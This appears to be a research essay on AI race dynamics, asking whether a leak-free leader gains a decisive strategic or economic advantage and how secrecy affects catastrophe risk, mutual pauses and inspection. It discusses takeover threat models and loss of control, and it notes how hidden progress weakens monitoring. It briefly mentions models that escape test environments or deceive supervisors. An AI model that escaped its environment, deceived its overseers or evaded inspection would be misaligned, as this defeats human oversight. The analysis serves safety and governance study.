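In Gan's model, the follower continues the same research programme whatever the leader does. A real follower would probably respond to losing its best source of ideas. In Benhabib and Spiegel's framework, a country assigns its skilled people to imitation as long as that yields more than innovation, then moves them to innovation. A company with hundreds of engineers distilling a rival's models could likewise move them to its own research. If the follower in the full model responded to complete secrecy by making its own research 50% faster, it would catch a halted leader in about 16 months instead of 20. The leader would lose more than half of the time secrecy had gained it.

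The leader's response could have the opposite effect. The leader might sell more because customers would have fewer alternatives, and spend the income on chips and research. RAND has modelled this kind of feedback, but Gan's follower equation leaves it out.

The follower could also put more effort into theft, and a year without leaks doesn't rule out a single large loss later. In the worked example, a thief who took the leader's weights would normally gain about 6 units of capability. After a year of perfect secrecy, the same thief would gain 15.6 units, provided it had enough chips to run the model.

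## When would a lead without leaks become self-reinforcing?

If nothing leaks and both developers advance at constant speeds, the leader pulls away by the same amount every month. A lead is self-reinforcing if it grows faster the larger it gets, because being ahead helps the leader advance. Better AI might speed up AI research or bring in income that pays for more chips. But the follower might also get these benefits as its AI improves, so the lead may not grow at an increasing rate even if the leader keeps every secret.

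### The case for hoarding

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage that would allow "complete world domination" a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a single project could gain one even if AI progress were gradual. He was disagreeing with one common view, that this would take a sudden leap because gradual progress would let ideas spread and rivals stay close. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, assumed that AI would transform the world like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and he saw at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

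Kokotajlo thought, based on military history, that at several points in the past 300 years the strongest nation could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is between about four months and three years.

A lead could become self-reinforcing if projects hoard their ideas. In Kokotajlo's simple model, several projects discover ideas, and each chooses whether to publish or hoard them. Anyone can use a published idea, while only its discoverer can use a hoarded one. The project with the biggest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even if its rivals together discover far more. If having more ideas also makes research faster, its lead over the runner-up grows.

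Leaks could prevent this, but Kokotajlo expected them to become only slightly more common, because employees, spies and companies would still move at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but it had to guard an entire economy for decades, whereas an AI project might have to guard its secrets for only a few years. Kokotajlo also thought investors or a government could support a project for about five years while it withheld its products.

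### Why faster progress can shrink a lead

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that the argument had mistakenly treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. When everyone discovers ideas ten times faster, a leader needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

This matters most when research is largely public. In Kokotajlo's example, the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets the other 90% from public research. Suppose, for illustration, that it gains 100 ideas a year and is 300 ideas, or three years, ahead. All research then becomes ten times faster. The follower receives the same public ideas, so if the two sides' own discoveries also keep pace with each other, the leader is still 300 ideas ahead. But it now gains 1,000 ideas a year, so its lead has shrunk to less than four months.

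The leader can rebuild its lead only from its own discoveries. Even if the follower discovered nothing itself, the gap would grow by just 100 ideas a year, and the leader would need 27 years to get three years ahead again. The leader would need nine years if it discovered 30% of its new ideas in-house, and three years if it discovered 90%.

Secrecy therefore matters most once the leader produces most of its progress itself. Even a company that publishes nothing can't keep from its rivals an idea that came from a university or a Chinese developer's technical report. But AI could quickly raise the leader's share of new ideas. If a leader that discovers 10 of every 100 new ideas used AI to make its own research 20 times as productive, while everyone else continued as before, its share would rise to 69%. Rivals with AI of their own would keep the share lower. Even so, Kokotajlo thought that doing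 30% of the relevant research at the start of a multi-year acceleration would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

### A constant lag can become a wide gap

Automated research could widen the capability gap between two developers while the calendar lag between them stays the same. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes some people's belief that once AI systems do the research, a gap in capability "could only grow over time", so that even a small lead would become insurmountable. Kokotajlo compares a growing gap with a constant lag to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

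An AI race works the same way if nothing leaks and the follower has the same resources at each stage as the leader had. The table applies a three-month lag to the full-speed path in *Agreements Have a Clock*. On that paper's capability scale, AI automates software engineering at 0 and surpasses top human experts at 1. The values follow from the paper's equations.

| Month | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
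|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The lag never changes, but the gap grows about twelvefold, mostly in the last three months.

If the follower has as much computing power as the leader on the same date, even the lag shrinks. Computing power grows over time on this path, so the follower, arriving later, has more of it at each stage than the leader had. A follower that reaches capability 0 three months late reaches capability 1 only 1.1 months late. When the leader reaches capability 1, the capability gap is 0.29 instead of 0.51. A growing supply of chips helps both sides, just as public ideas do.

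A wide gap may matter a great deal even if it is brief. For three months, the leader in the table would have AI that surpassed the best human experts while its follower's AI still fell well short. The leader might use the time to secure something lasting, such as most of the world's new chips. If it didn't, the follower would have equally good AI three months later.

### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

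One lasting use of a lead would be economic growth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, explores how a leader might gain a decisive advantage this way without attacking anyone. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, so a larger economy may grow faster than a smaller one. The essay illustrates this with the formula

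Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the economy's initial size, t is time and k sets the speed. Take a leader whose economy starts out twice as large as the follower's. If both grew at the same ordinary rate, it would stay twice as large. Under this formula, it is three times as large by the time it has doubled in size, and 11 times as large by the time it has grown tenfold.

The formula leaves out trade and the spread of technology. If the other countries traded with one another, the leader would need more than half of the world's output to outgrow them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The country's companies would want to sell abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Once the leader reached the limits of technology, the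 others would catch up unless the leader had already claimed most of some new resource, such as solar energy in space.

A single company would find this harder than a country would, although it could coordinate more easily. In the essay's deliberately generous example, a company starts with $1 trillion of machinery that doubles every month. After nine months it has $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. The author expected machinery to take about a year to double at first, but later thought that a burst of progress in AI software could make faster growth more plausible.

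The faster others can copy, the more secrecy the leader needs. In an online discussion of the essay, also titled *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that human engineers take months to work out a new product's design by taking it apart, however quickly the leader's AI invented it. If progress is 100 times faster than today, the copy will probably be obsolete before they finish. The essay's author replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, because a copier has some clues to start from. They disagreed partly because Kokotajlo had in mind a leader whose rivals had no comparable AI. He agreed that copying might become almost 100 times as fast if everyone had it.

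In the earlier worked example, the follower stays 6 units, or six months, behind. If both sides' research becomes ten times as fast but the leak rate stays the same, the gap formula implies that the gap eventually settles at 60 units. The follower is still six months behind, but those six months now contain as much progress as five years did at the old pace. If leaks also become ten times as fast, the gap stays at 6 units and the lag shrinks to 18 days. So if copying doesn't speed up along with research, the leader would get much of what it hopes to gain from secrecy, even if it guarded its secrets no better than before.

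### When a lead pays for itself

A lead becomes self-reinforcing in time as well as in capability if it gives the leader resources that the follower won't have when it reaches the same stage. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models this for two competing economies. A leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead keeps widening the gap in income and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, this doesn't imply that the leader could conquer or coerce anyone.

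The model tracks a technology gap, x (how good each side's AI is), and a deployment gap, z (how much work each economy gets from AI). Both are differences between logarithms, so x = 0.69 means that the leader's technology is twice as good, and x = 1.39 means that it is four times as good. Once any temporary head start has ended, and while chips are plentiful, the gaps change each year at these rates:

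- technology gap: λx·x + β·z
- deployment gap: ρ·x + λz·z

The number λx describes how a technology gap affects its own growth. It is negative if followers copy and catch up; at −0.14, catching up alone would halve the gap in about five years. Similarly, λz is negative because followers adopt AI too. The other two numbers measure effects that help the leader. Wide use of AI improves the technology through experience (β), and better technology leads to wider use (ρ).

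Whether a lead fades depends on how these forces combine. Suppose that β is 0.1, ρ is 0.2 and λz is −0.2. A technology gap of 1 is then just enough to sustain a deployment gap of 1, because the 0.2 that it adds each year equals the 0.2 that followers take away. That deployment gap adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap. If λx is −0.14, followers take away 0.14 for each unit of technology gap, so both gaps shrink. If λx is −0.05, they take away only 0.05, so both gaps grow. In general, when λx and λz are both negative, a lead fades only if

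λx·λz > β·ρ.

As secrecy pushes λx towards zero, so does the left side. Any positive feedback between technology and deployment is then enough to make the gap grow without limit. Sytsma does not examine perfect secrecy, but this result follows from the condition. The same is true when chips are scarce, provided the leader reinvests some of its income in hardware and learns from using it.

With λz at −0.2 and βρ at 0.02, the threshold is λx = −0.10. The table shows how the gap behaves in the long run for different values of λx. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real race.

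| λx | Long-run behaviour of the gap |
|---|---|
| −0.20 | halves every 12 years |
| −0.14 | halves every 27 years |
| −0.10 | stays the same |
| −0.05 | doubles every 20 years |
| 0 | doubles every 9.5 years |
| 0.10 | doubles every 4.4 years |
| 0.50 | doubles every 1.3 years |

Divergence can therefore be very slow. With no diffusion at all, a leader whose technology is twice as good as the follower's would have technology four times as good after 9.5 years. That doubles the gap, which is measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two. In a two-year race, the gap would grow by only about 16%, so a leader could cross the threshold without its lead growing much before the race ended.

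The two formal models also differ widely on how fast knowledge spreads. The leak rate in *Agreements Have a Clock*, 10.6% a month, corresponds to about −1.3 a year, more than four times the fastest rate Sytsma considers (−0.30). At that rate, the leader in this example would have to stop about 92% of leaks before its lead became self-reinforcing. The comparison is rough because the models measure capability on different scales, but it suggests that partial secrecy might not be enough.

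Positive values of λx represent AI research that speeds itself up. Sytsma's upper limit of 0.5 assumes that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the technology gap, and that three quarters of the extra progress spreads beyond the leader. If none of it spread, λx would be about 2.1, and the gap would double every four months. That is probably too fast, because a leader whose research is four times as fast gains a steady amount each year, whereas λx makes the gain grow in proportion to the gap. Even so, secrecy should matter much more when research accelerates itself than when the only feedback comes from deployment.

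### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the full model, which includes chips and other capital, 4,000 times. Each run drew its parameters at random from wide ranges, because nobody knows the true values. The leader started with an advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. Sytsma recorded whether the gap tended to fade or grow, and whether the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If they started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to get that far ahead.

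The gap faded in about a fifth of the runs and reached 100-fold in about half (2,024). In 1,942 of these, the main cause was AI research accelerating itself. In another 80, it was reinvestment, as the leader spent its extra income on hardware, used more AI and learned from using it. Feedback between technology and deployment was the main cause in only two, because a leader that expands its use of AI usually runs short of chips.

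The chosen ranges explain much of this pattern. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs had self-accelerating research by assumption. Combining that range with the published totals gives an approximate breakdown.

| λx | Runs | Gap faded | Gap grew but stayed below 100-fold | Gap reached 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | about 2,500 | 0 | about 560 | 1,942 |
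| Negative | about 1,500 | about 840 | about 570 | 82 |

A 100-fold gap appeared in about 78% of the runs with self-accelerating research but in only 5% of the others. This contrast suggests that the outcome depends mainly on whether AI research accelerates itself. Neither figure is the probability of such a gap in the real world.

Many of the growing gaps were also small. In the runs that diverged without reaching a 100-fold gap, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. A longer head start hardly changed how often gaps faded, but it made the growing ones larger. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs that reached a 100-fold gap rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one.

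Self-accelerating research also left the follower less time to respond. In Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to the 100-fold gap was about 10 years with self-accelerating research and 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-accelerating research took only three years. In further simulations, the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, then restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more capacity. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-accelerating research, but in only 12% of the cases with it.

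### What could stop the gap from growing

Sytsma's equations are linear, so λx is the same whether the leader is slightly ahead or 100 times ahead. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, the gap would settle at a large but finite size. In the illustrative example, the gap stops growing once λx falls to −0.10. If λx starts at zero and falls by 0.05 for each unit of gap, the gap stops at 2, where the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's. If λx falls by only 0.01 per unit, the limit is too high to matter much, because the gap grows to 10, a ratio of about 22,000.

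A wide gap might not help the follower this much if nothing leaked. The follower might see from the leader's achievements which approaches were worth trying, but it could not copy the details. Benhabib and Spiegel's data on countries even suggest that a wide gap hinders the follower, since the countries furthest behind learned least from the leader.

Research may also get harder as AI improves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this "frontier hardness" and weighs it against the boost that better AI gives to research. Some of that boost may be lost during development, and the rest arrives only after a delay. For example, if each generation of AI made research 50% faster but the next generation took 60% more work, each would take about 7% longer than the last. If the next took only 40% more work, each would take about 7% less time. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests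 that the boost has recently outweighed the added difficulty, but not that it will continue to. If progress slows, a constant three-month lag becomes a smaller and smaller gap in capability, even with perfect secrecy.

A follower with more computing power than the leader could catch up without any leaks. On the path in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that reached capability 0 three months after the leader would catch up by capability 1 if it had about 25% more computing power. With ten times the leader's computing power, it could start 14 months late and still catch up by then. Kokotajlo had suggested that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead. In the discussion of Forethought's essay, he accepted that the United States would catch up fairly quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

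An American leader has less to fear from China than from other American companies, since Anthropic describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. Google, for instance, overtook OpenAI's o1 in about three months. A leader could use its income to buy more chips than such a rival, but Sytsma estimates that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory 2.5 to 6.5 years. So a lead of a few months might be gone before the new chips arrived.

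## Would a leader without leaks make the race safer or more dangerous?

A leader that stopped every leak would have more time before its followers caught up. It could use that time to make its AI safer or to get further ahead, and its followers would have to decide how to respond to a rival they could no longer learn from. No AI developer has been in this position, so the evidence comes from formal models, historical comparisons and role-playing games.

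### What a longer lead can buy

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates how much a longer lead could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The monthly danger is

(danger from using current models + danger from training stronger ones) × e^−S,

where S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds.

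If both sides race at full speed, the probability of a catastrophe is 80%. The leader can lower it to 29% by first pausing capability research for 12 months and moving the computing power to safety research. A longer pause would let the follower overtake it. Halving the leak rate lowers the probability to 18%. About 4.4 points of this reduction would occur even if the leader still paused for only 12 months, because the follower advances more slowly in that time. The other 6.9 points come from extending the pause to just over 15 months, which the leader can now do without losing its lead.

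All of this depends on the leader choosing to pause. A leader racing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe even with no follower, so secrecy without a pause could lower the 80% chance of catastrophe by only about five points. What the leader does during the pause also matters. If it gave all its computing power to customers for 12 months and did no safety research, the chance of catastrophe would be 71%.

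The percentages are either assumptions of a scenario or results calculated from them. The 75% is a judgement that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other inputs so that the model would reproduce it. When Gan lengthened the full-speed race from 18 months to 36, the chance of catastrophe under the leader's best pause rose from 29% to 49%. The model is therefore more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the chance of catastrophe under any one of them.

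The 29% and the 18% are both based on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as one side's AI surpasses top human experts, for instance because the winner intervenes to stop the other side's programme. This assumption matters more than any of the inputs above. If the follower instead carries on until its own AI reaches that level, the leader's 12-month pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe, because it mostly delays a disaster that the follower causes.

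### How followers might respond

A follower cut off from the leader's knowledge would look for ways to compensate. The table compares some of them using the earlier worked example, assuming that a thief can run stolen weights and build on them. In that example, the follower starts 6 units behind and gains 0.2 units a month on its own, while the leader gains 1.

| Follower's response | What it changes | Gap after a year without leaks |
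|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 15.6 units |
| Doubles its own research speed | raises a | 13.1 units |
| Stops the leader's work for three months | lowers ν | 12.6 units |
| Steals the weights just before the leaks stop | cuts G once | 9.6 units |
| Steals the weights at the end of the year | cuts G once | 0 units |

A follower gains far more in a year from theft than from extra research, so if it expects the leader to close its leaks, it has a strong reason to steal early. It would probably have plenty of warning, since Dean expected the move from level 3 to level 5 to take about 12 months. Early theft would wipe out the lead that secrecy was supposed to protect, even if the leader then closed every leak. A leader that announced a security programme before protecting its weights could prompt the follower to steal them.

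Followers could also pool their research or spend more on it, both of which raise a. In Gan's full model, four equal developers that combined their chips would work only twice as fast as one alone. Chinese developers would gain less because they already share much of their work. Export controls would also make it hard for them to buy many more chips. These responses offset secrecy only slowly, but unlike stolen knowledge, a larger research programme keeps producing results.

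Sabotage slows the leader down without improving the follower's research or reopening a leak. The follower in the example would have to keep the leader idle about 80% of the time to stop the gap from growing through sabotage alone. A single intrusion would achieve little, so a government that relied on sabotage would have an incentive to launch repeated or very destructive attacks.

Several writers on international security expect such attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race to build a superintelligence that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It argues that a country could try to build one without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman think it unlikely that anyone could hide a project of that size. If they are right, a leader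 that closes its leaks removes its rivals' remaining reason for restraint, because they have less hope of winning when they can no longer learn from the leader.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 role-playing games in which players ran governments and AI companies. Players stole weights or algorithmic secrets in nearly every game, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the games were designed around a race, the players faced none of the real risks of war, and the findings are the facilitators' reflections, not counts. The games do show that people in the follower's position readily think of theft and force.

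*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a country racing to build AGI may never get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because its rivals can steal the weights or attack the data centres. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of mental work. The rivals' ability to steal or sabotage gives the leader less reason to race and gives the rivals less reason to panic.

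AI that improves the leader's security would weaken both threats. It would first make theft harder and could then prevent sabotage through computer networks, leaving the follower with only physical attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that AI could undermine the threat of retaliation by helping a country locate its opponent's nuclear missiles and submarines. As Gan notes, they recognise that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A follower that expects its threats to weaken has a reason to carry them out sooner.

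Whether a follower would risk a war to stop the leader depends on what it thinks the leader will do with its lead. A government may take that risk if it expects to be conquered, but probably won't if it expects only to get better software a year late. For most of the past few years, the delay has been the more realistic expectation, but that would change if a leader's AI began to improve itself much faster than anyone else's.

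### Hiding know-how and hiding progress

A leader can hide its know-how (the methods and weights that a follower could use), its progress (how capable its best AI is), or both. A company that publishes test scores but no methods hides only its know-how, while one that keeps its best model internal and says nothing about it hides both.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how knowledge of progress affects risk-taking when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

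The table gives the probability of disaster for two teams, calculated from their formulas. A larger μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

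The race is safest when neither team knows either team's capability, because a team then can't tell whether taking a risk would be worthwhile. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a disaster is likely only if both are weak. When both capabilities are known, close races are dangerous because the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to the maximum of 1. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.6 means 40%.

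This last result is an argument for hiding know-how but not progress. If closing the leaks widens the gap and both teams can see it, the leader can be more careful. If the follower can't see the gap, it may keep taking risks in a race it has little chance of winning.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. With two states and performances k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety), the first state wins with probability

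1 / (1 + e^−m(k₁ − k₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race and the e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. If m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 wins 95%. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, and the model becomes the earlier one.

Luck affects whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. Below that, states that discover they are close in capability gain little by cutting corners, since luck may decide the race anyway, while states that discover they are far apart compete less. It remains at least as safe for states to know nothing, even about their own capability, as to know only their own. But a modern developer tests its models constantly, so it will know something about its own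 capability.

Whether a leader should reveal its progress thus depends partly on how decisive a small lead is. So far small leads haven't been very decisive in AI, since OpenAI lost the lead it had with o1 within months and stayed in business. That could change if AI research starts to accelerate itself. Both models also leave out much of a real race. They assume that each team chooses its safety level once, that nobody can learn from anyone else's methods, and that every bit of safety given up adds the same amount of performance.

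That last assumption is questionable. In Gan's model, developers at full speed use 5% of their computing power for safety and 50% for capability research. Moving all of the safety share to capability research would speed them up by only about 5%. If safety mainly required computing power, a race would give developers little reason to neglect safety. They are probably more tempted to skip the weeks of testing before a more powerful model goes into use.

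Followers have both overestimated and underestimated hidden programmes. In 1957 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built quickly to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, completed its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

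A secretive AI leader today looks more like the Soviet Union in 1957 than like South Africa. Followers already know that the leading companies have unreleased models, and they can see the data centres. If the leader kept quiet, followers would have to guess how far ahead it was, and a government that fears for its security may assume the worst.

A visible lead doesn't reassure every rival, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing state with a moderate rivalry with the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up, so closing leaks would help by keeping it behind. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in the same line of research, a wider gap makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high. A bitter rival that is far behind may take the risk because it has little to lose.

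### Why hidden progress undermines a pause

In Gan's first scenario the leader pauses alone, so the follower's progress limits how long the leader can wait. If both sides paused for 24 months and continued their safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 7%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. But each side would gain by secretly breaking the pause.

Gan analyses this as a game with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. A cheat that is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other side resumes its own research and the race is on again. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth

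1.0p + 3.2(1 − p),

which is less than 2.5 when p is above about 32%. Inspectors don't have to catch every cheat, but they must have a reasonable chance of doing so before it is too late to respond.

A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Inspectors can reach the 32% chance of detection in that time if they have roughly a 3% chance of finding the cheating in any month. But the catch-up time shrinks as computing power grows. If the follower starts cheating after 24 months of honest pausing, it needs only 5.7 months, so inspectors would need more than double the 3% monthly chance.

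Better monitoring costs more. In the example, the two countries are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring after 18.9 months. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last for 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, neither country would sign.

Hiding progress does the most harm here. If a leader has superb security, few human insiders and AI agents doing most of its research, a foreign inspector or spy has little to notice. Fewer people could reveal a secret training run, and surveillance might stop them from speaking, as it might with other whistleblowers. If these measures doubled the cost of monitoring the leader, the agreement in Gan's example would be impossible. The follower might refuse to pause even if the leader sincerely intended to.

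Hiding know-how has the opposite effect. Halving the leak rate gives inspectors almost three more months to catch a follower that cheats at the start of the pause. This helps deter the follower but not the leader. Gan assumes the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.

The example may also overstate the value of a temporary lead. In Gan's own calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first once it resumes. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can do something lasting with a brief lead. And if a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, a leader that discovered cheating early would rather keep waiting than restart the race. Its threat to restart would not be credible until about six months of safety research had reduced that risk.

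Companies face a similar problem. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose AI becomes dangerous only when it gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. Each firm would do well if both kept to that speed, and each can threaten to race if the other does. But a firm sees its rival's models only after they are deployed. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and deployment comes six months after a model is developed. A firm that races can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed progress before its rival notices.

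If the danger is intermediate, the firms can sustain the safe pace only when the delay is short enough. If the danger is low enough, they race even without a delay, and if it is high enough, they can hold back however long the delay is, since racing would put the racer at too much risk. A leader that keeps its best models internal for longer lengthens the delay, even if it does so for safety. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress.

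*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents another model, in which two firms can stop for good but each learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if it had seen the other stop. But faster news doesn't always help, because when the firms have only moderate trust in each other, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

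### Safety research, oversight and power

Papers, departing staff and conversations between researchers carry both a leader's capability methods and its safety findings to its followers. A leader that closes all these channels therefore withholds knowledge that would make its followers' AI less dangerous.

In Gan's results, when both sides continue to the end, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe if the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader normally does. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47%. That improvement is much larger than the 11 points from halving the leak rate, though the two aren't directly comparable because they rest on different assumptions about when the danger ends. The follower's safety matters less if the winner can stop everyone else, but otherwise sharing safety research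 may be the most valuable thing a leader does.

Secrecy also makes outside oversight harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that many of the dangers of advanced AI need a political response, such as keeping it from malicious users or preventing a country that is losing the race from starting a war. Legislatures and the public need time and information to prepare one, and a race gives developers a reason to deny them both. Outsiders also find problems that a developer has missed. METR found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents, but this required three weeks of deep access, which a company determined to prevent every leak might have refused.

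A leader with few insiders also has fewer people who can object to how it uses its AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that a system powerful enough to dominate other countries would give its controllers similar power at home, and that building it quickly and in secret would exclude the public from the decision. Managers who planned to misuse their AI would have to persuade or deceive many people in a company of 2,000 informed employees, but very few in one with 100 insiders under constant surveillance and AI agents doing the work.

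This concern applies directly to the case for secrecy, because the 18% figure depends on a winner that can end its rival's dangerous programme. A developer or government able to do that would already have extraordinary power over other countries. If no one can be trusted with that power, the 18% may not describe a good outcome, since the model counts only catastrophes caused by AI failing or escaping control.

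### Protecting methods while sharing the rest

A leader could protect its weights and capability methods while sharing its safety findings and letting inspectors check how far its AI has advanced. In the models, this combination keeps most of the benefits of a longer lead and avoids much of the mistrust.

Sharing could also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, because countries that gave up nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty received help with peaceful nuclear technology. When the rewards of being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. Closing every leak might make the gap too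 large, but it would also give the leader more to offer, since the follower would have no reason to make concessions for knowledge it could steal.

Gan finds a similar benefit in safety research. If both countries commit to the same amount and inspectors can verify this, the mutual pause becomes safer and each country has more to lose by cheating. In the example, the agreement then lasts up to 25.5 months instead of 18.9. For this result, Gan assumes that safety knowledge never makes AI more capable.

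In practice, safety techniques and valuable secrets often overlap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as an alignment technique, a way of making AI behave as people intend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as their example of a secret worth stealing.

Safety findings can also reveal progress. If a leader warns that its new model can escape from a test environment, followers learn that a model can do this, and perhaps which kind of training led to it. Adding detail makes the warning more useful to other safety researchers but also helps rivals more. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its research show that companies already have to choose how much detail to share.

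Some findings can help a follower without revealing how to train a stronger model, such as a description of how a model deceived its supervisors, a test that detects this, or a design for monitoring agents. A training method that makes models follow instructions more reliably is harder to share safely, because reliability is much of what customers pay for. The leader could publish such methods once followers were likely to have found them anyway. But the better it kept its secrets, the longer followers would take to find these methods, and the longer the leader would have to wait before publishing.

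Inspection raises a similar problem. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposal for a pause by the United States and China, has inspectors count chips, audit data centres and confine training to approved sites. They could do much of this without learning any training methods. But the plan also calls for research to be transparent, which would give the follower the methods that the leader's security is meant to protect. In the constant-speed example, doubling the leak rate during a pause would cut the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. Transparency would therefore make the agreement easier to check but leave less time to respond to a violation.

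Inspectors could limit this by examining a developer's records on its premises and telling the other side only whether the developer had trained anything above an agreed limit. A yes-or-no answer can't reveal a training method, but the inspectors would still have seen the records, and a rival could bribe or threaten them like any other insider. The follower would also have to trust an answer it couldn't check. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that deception was common in their games even after players had agreed to slow down, so a bare assurance might not persuade anyone.

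Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that such agreements need. A leader that wants both security and an agreement would therefore do better to arrange for inspection while it is designing its defences. After years of hiding its research from outsiders, it will find it much harder to prove that the research has stopped.
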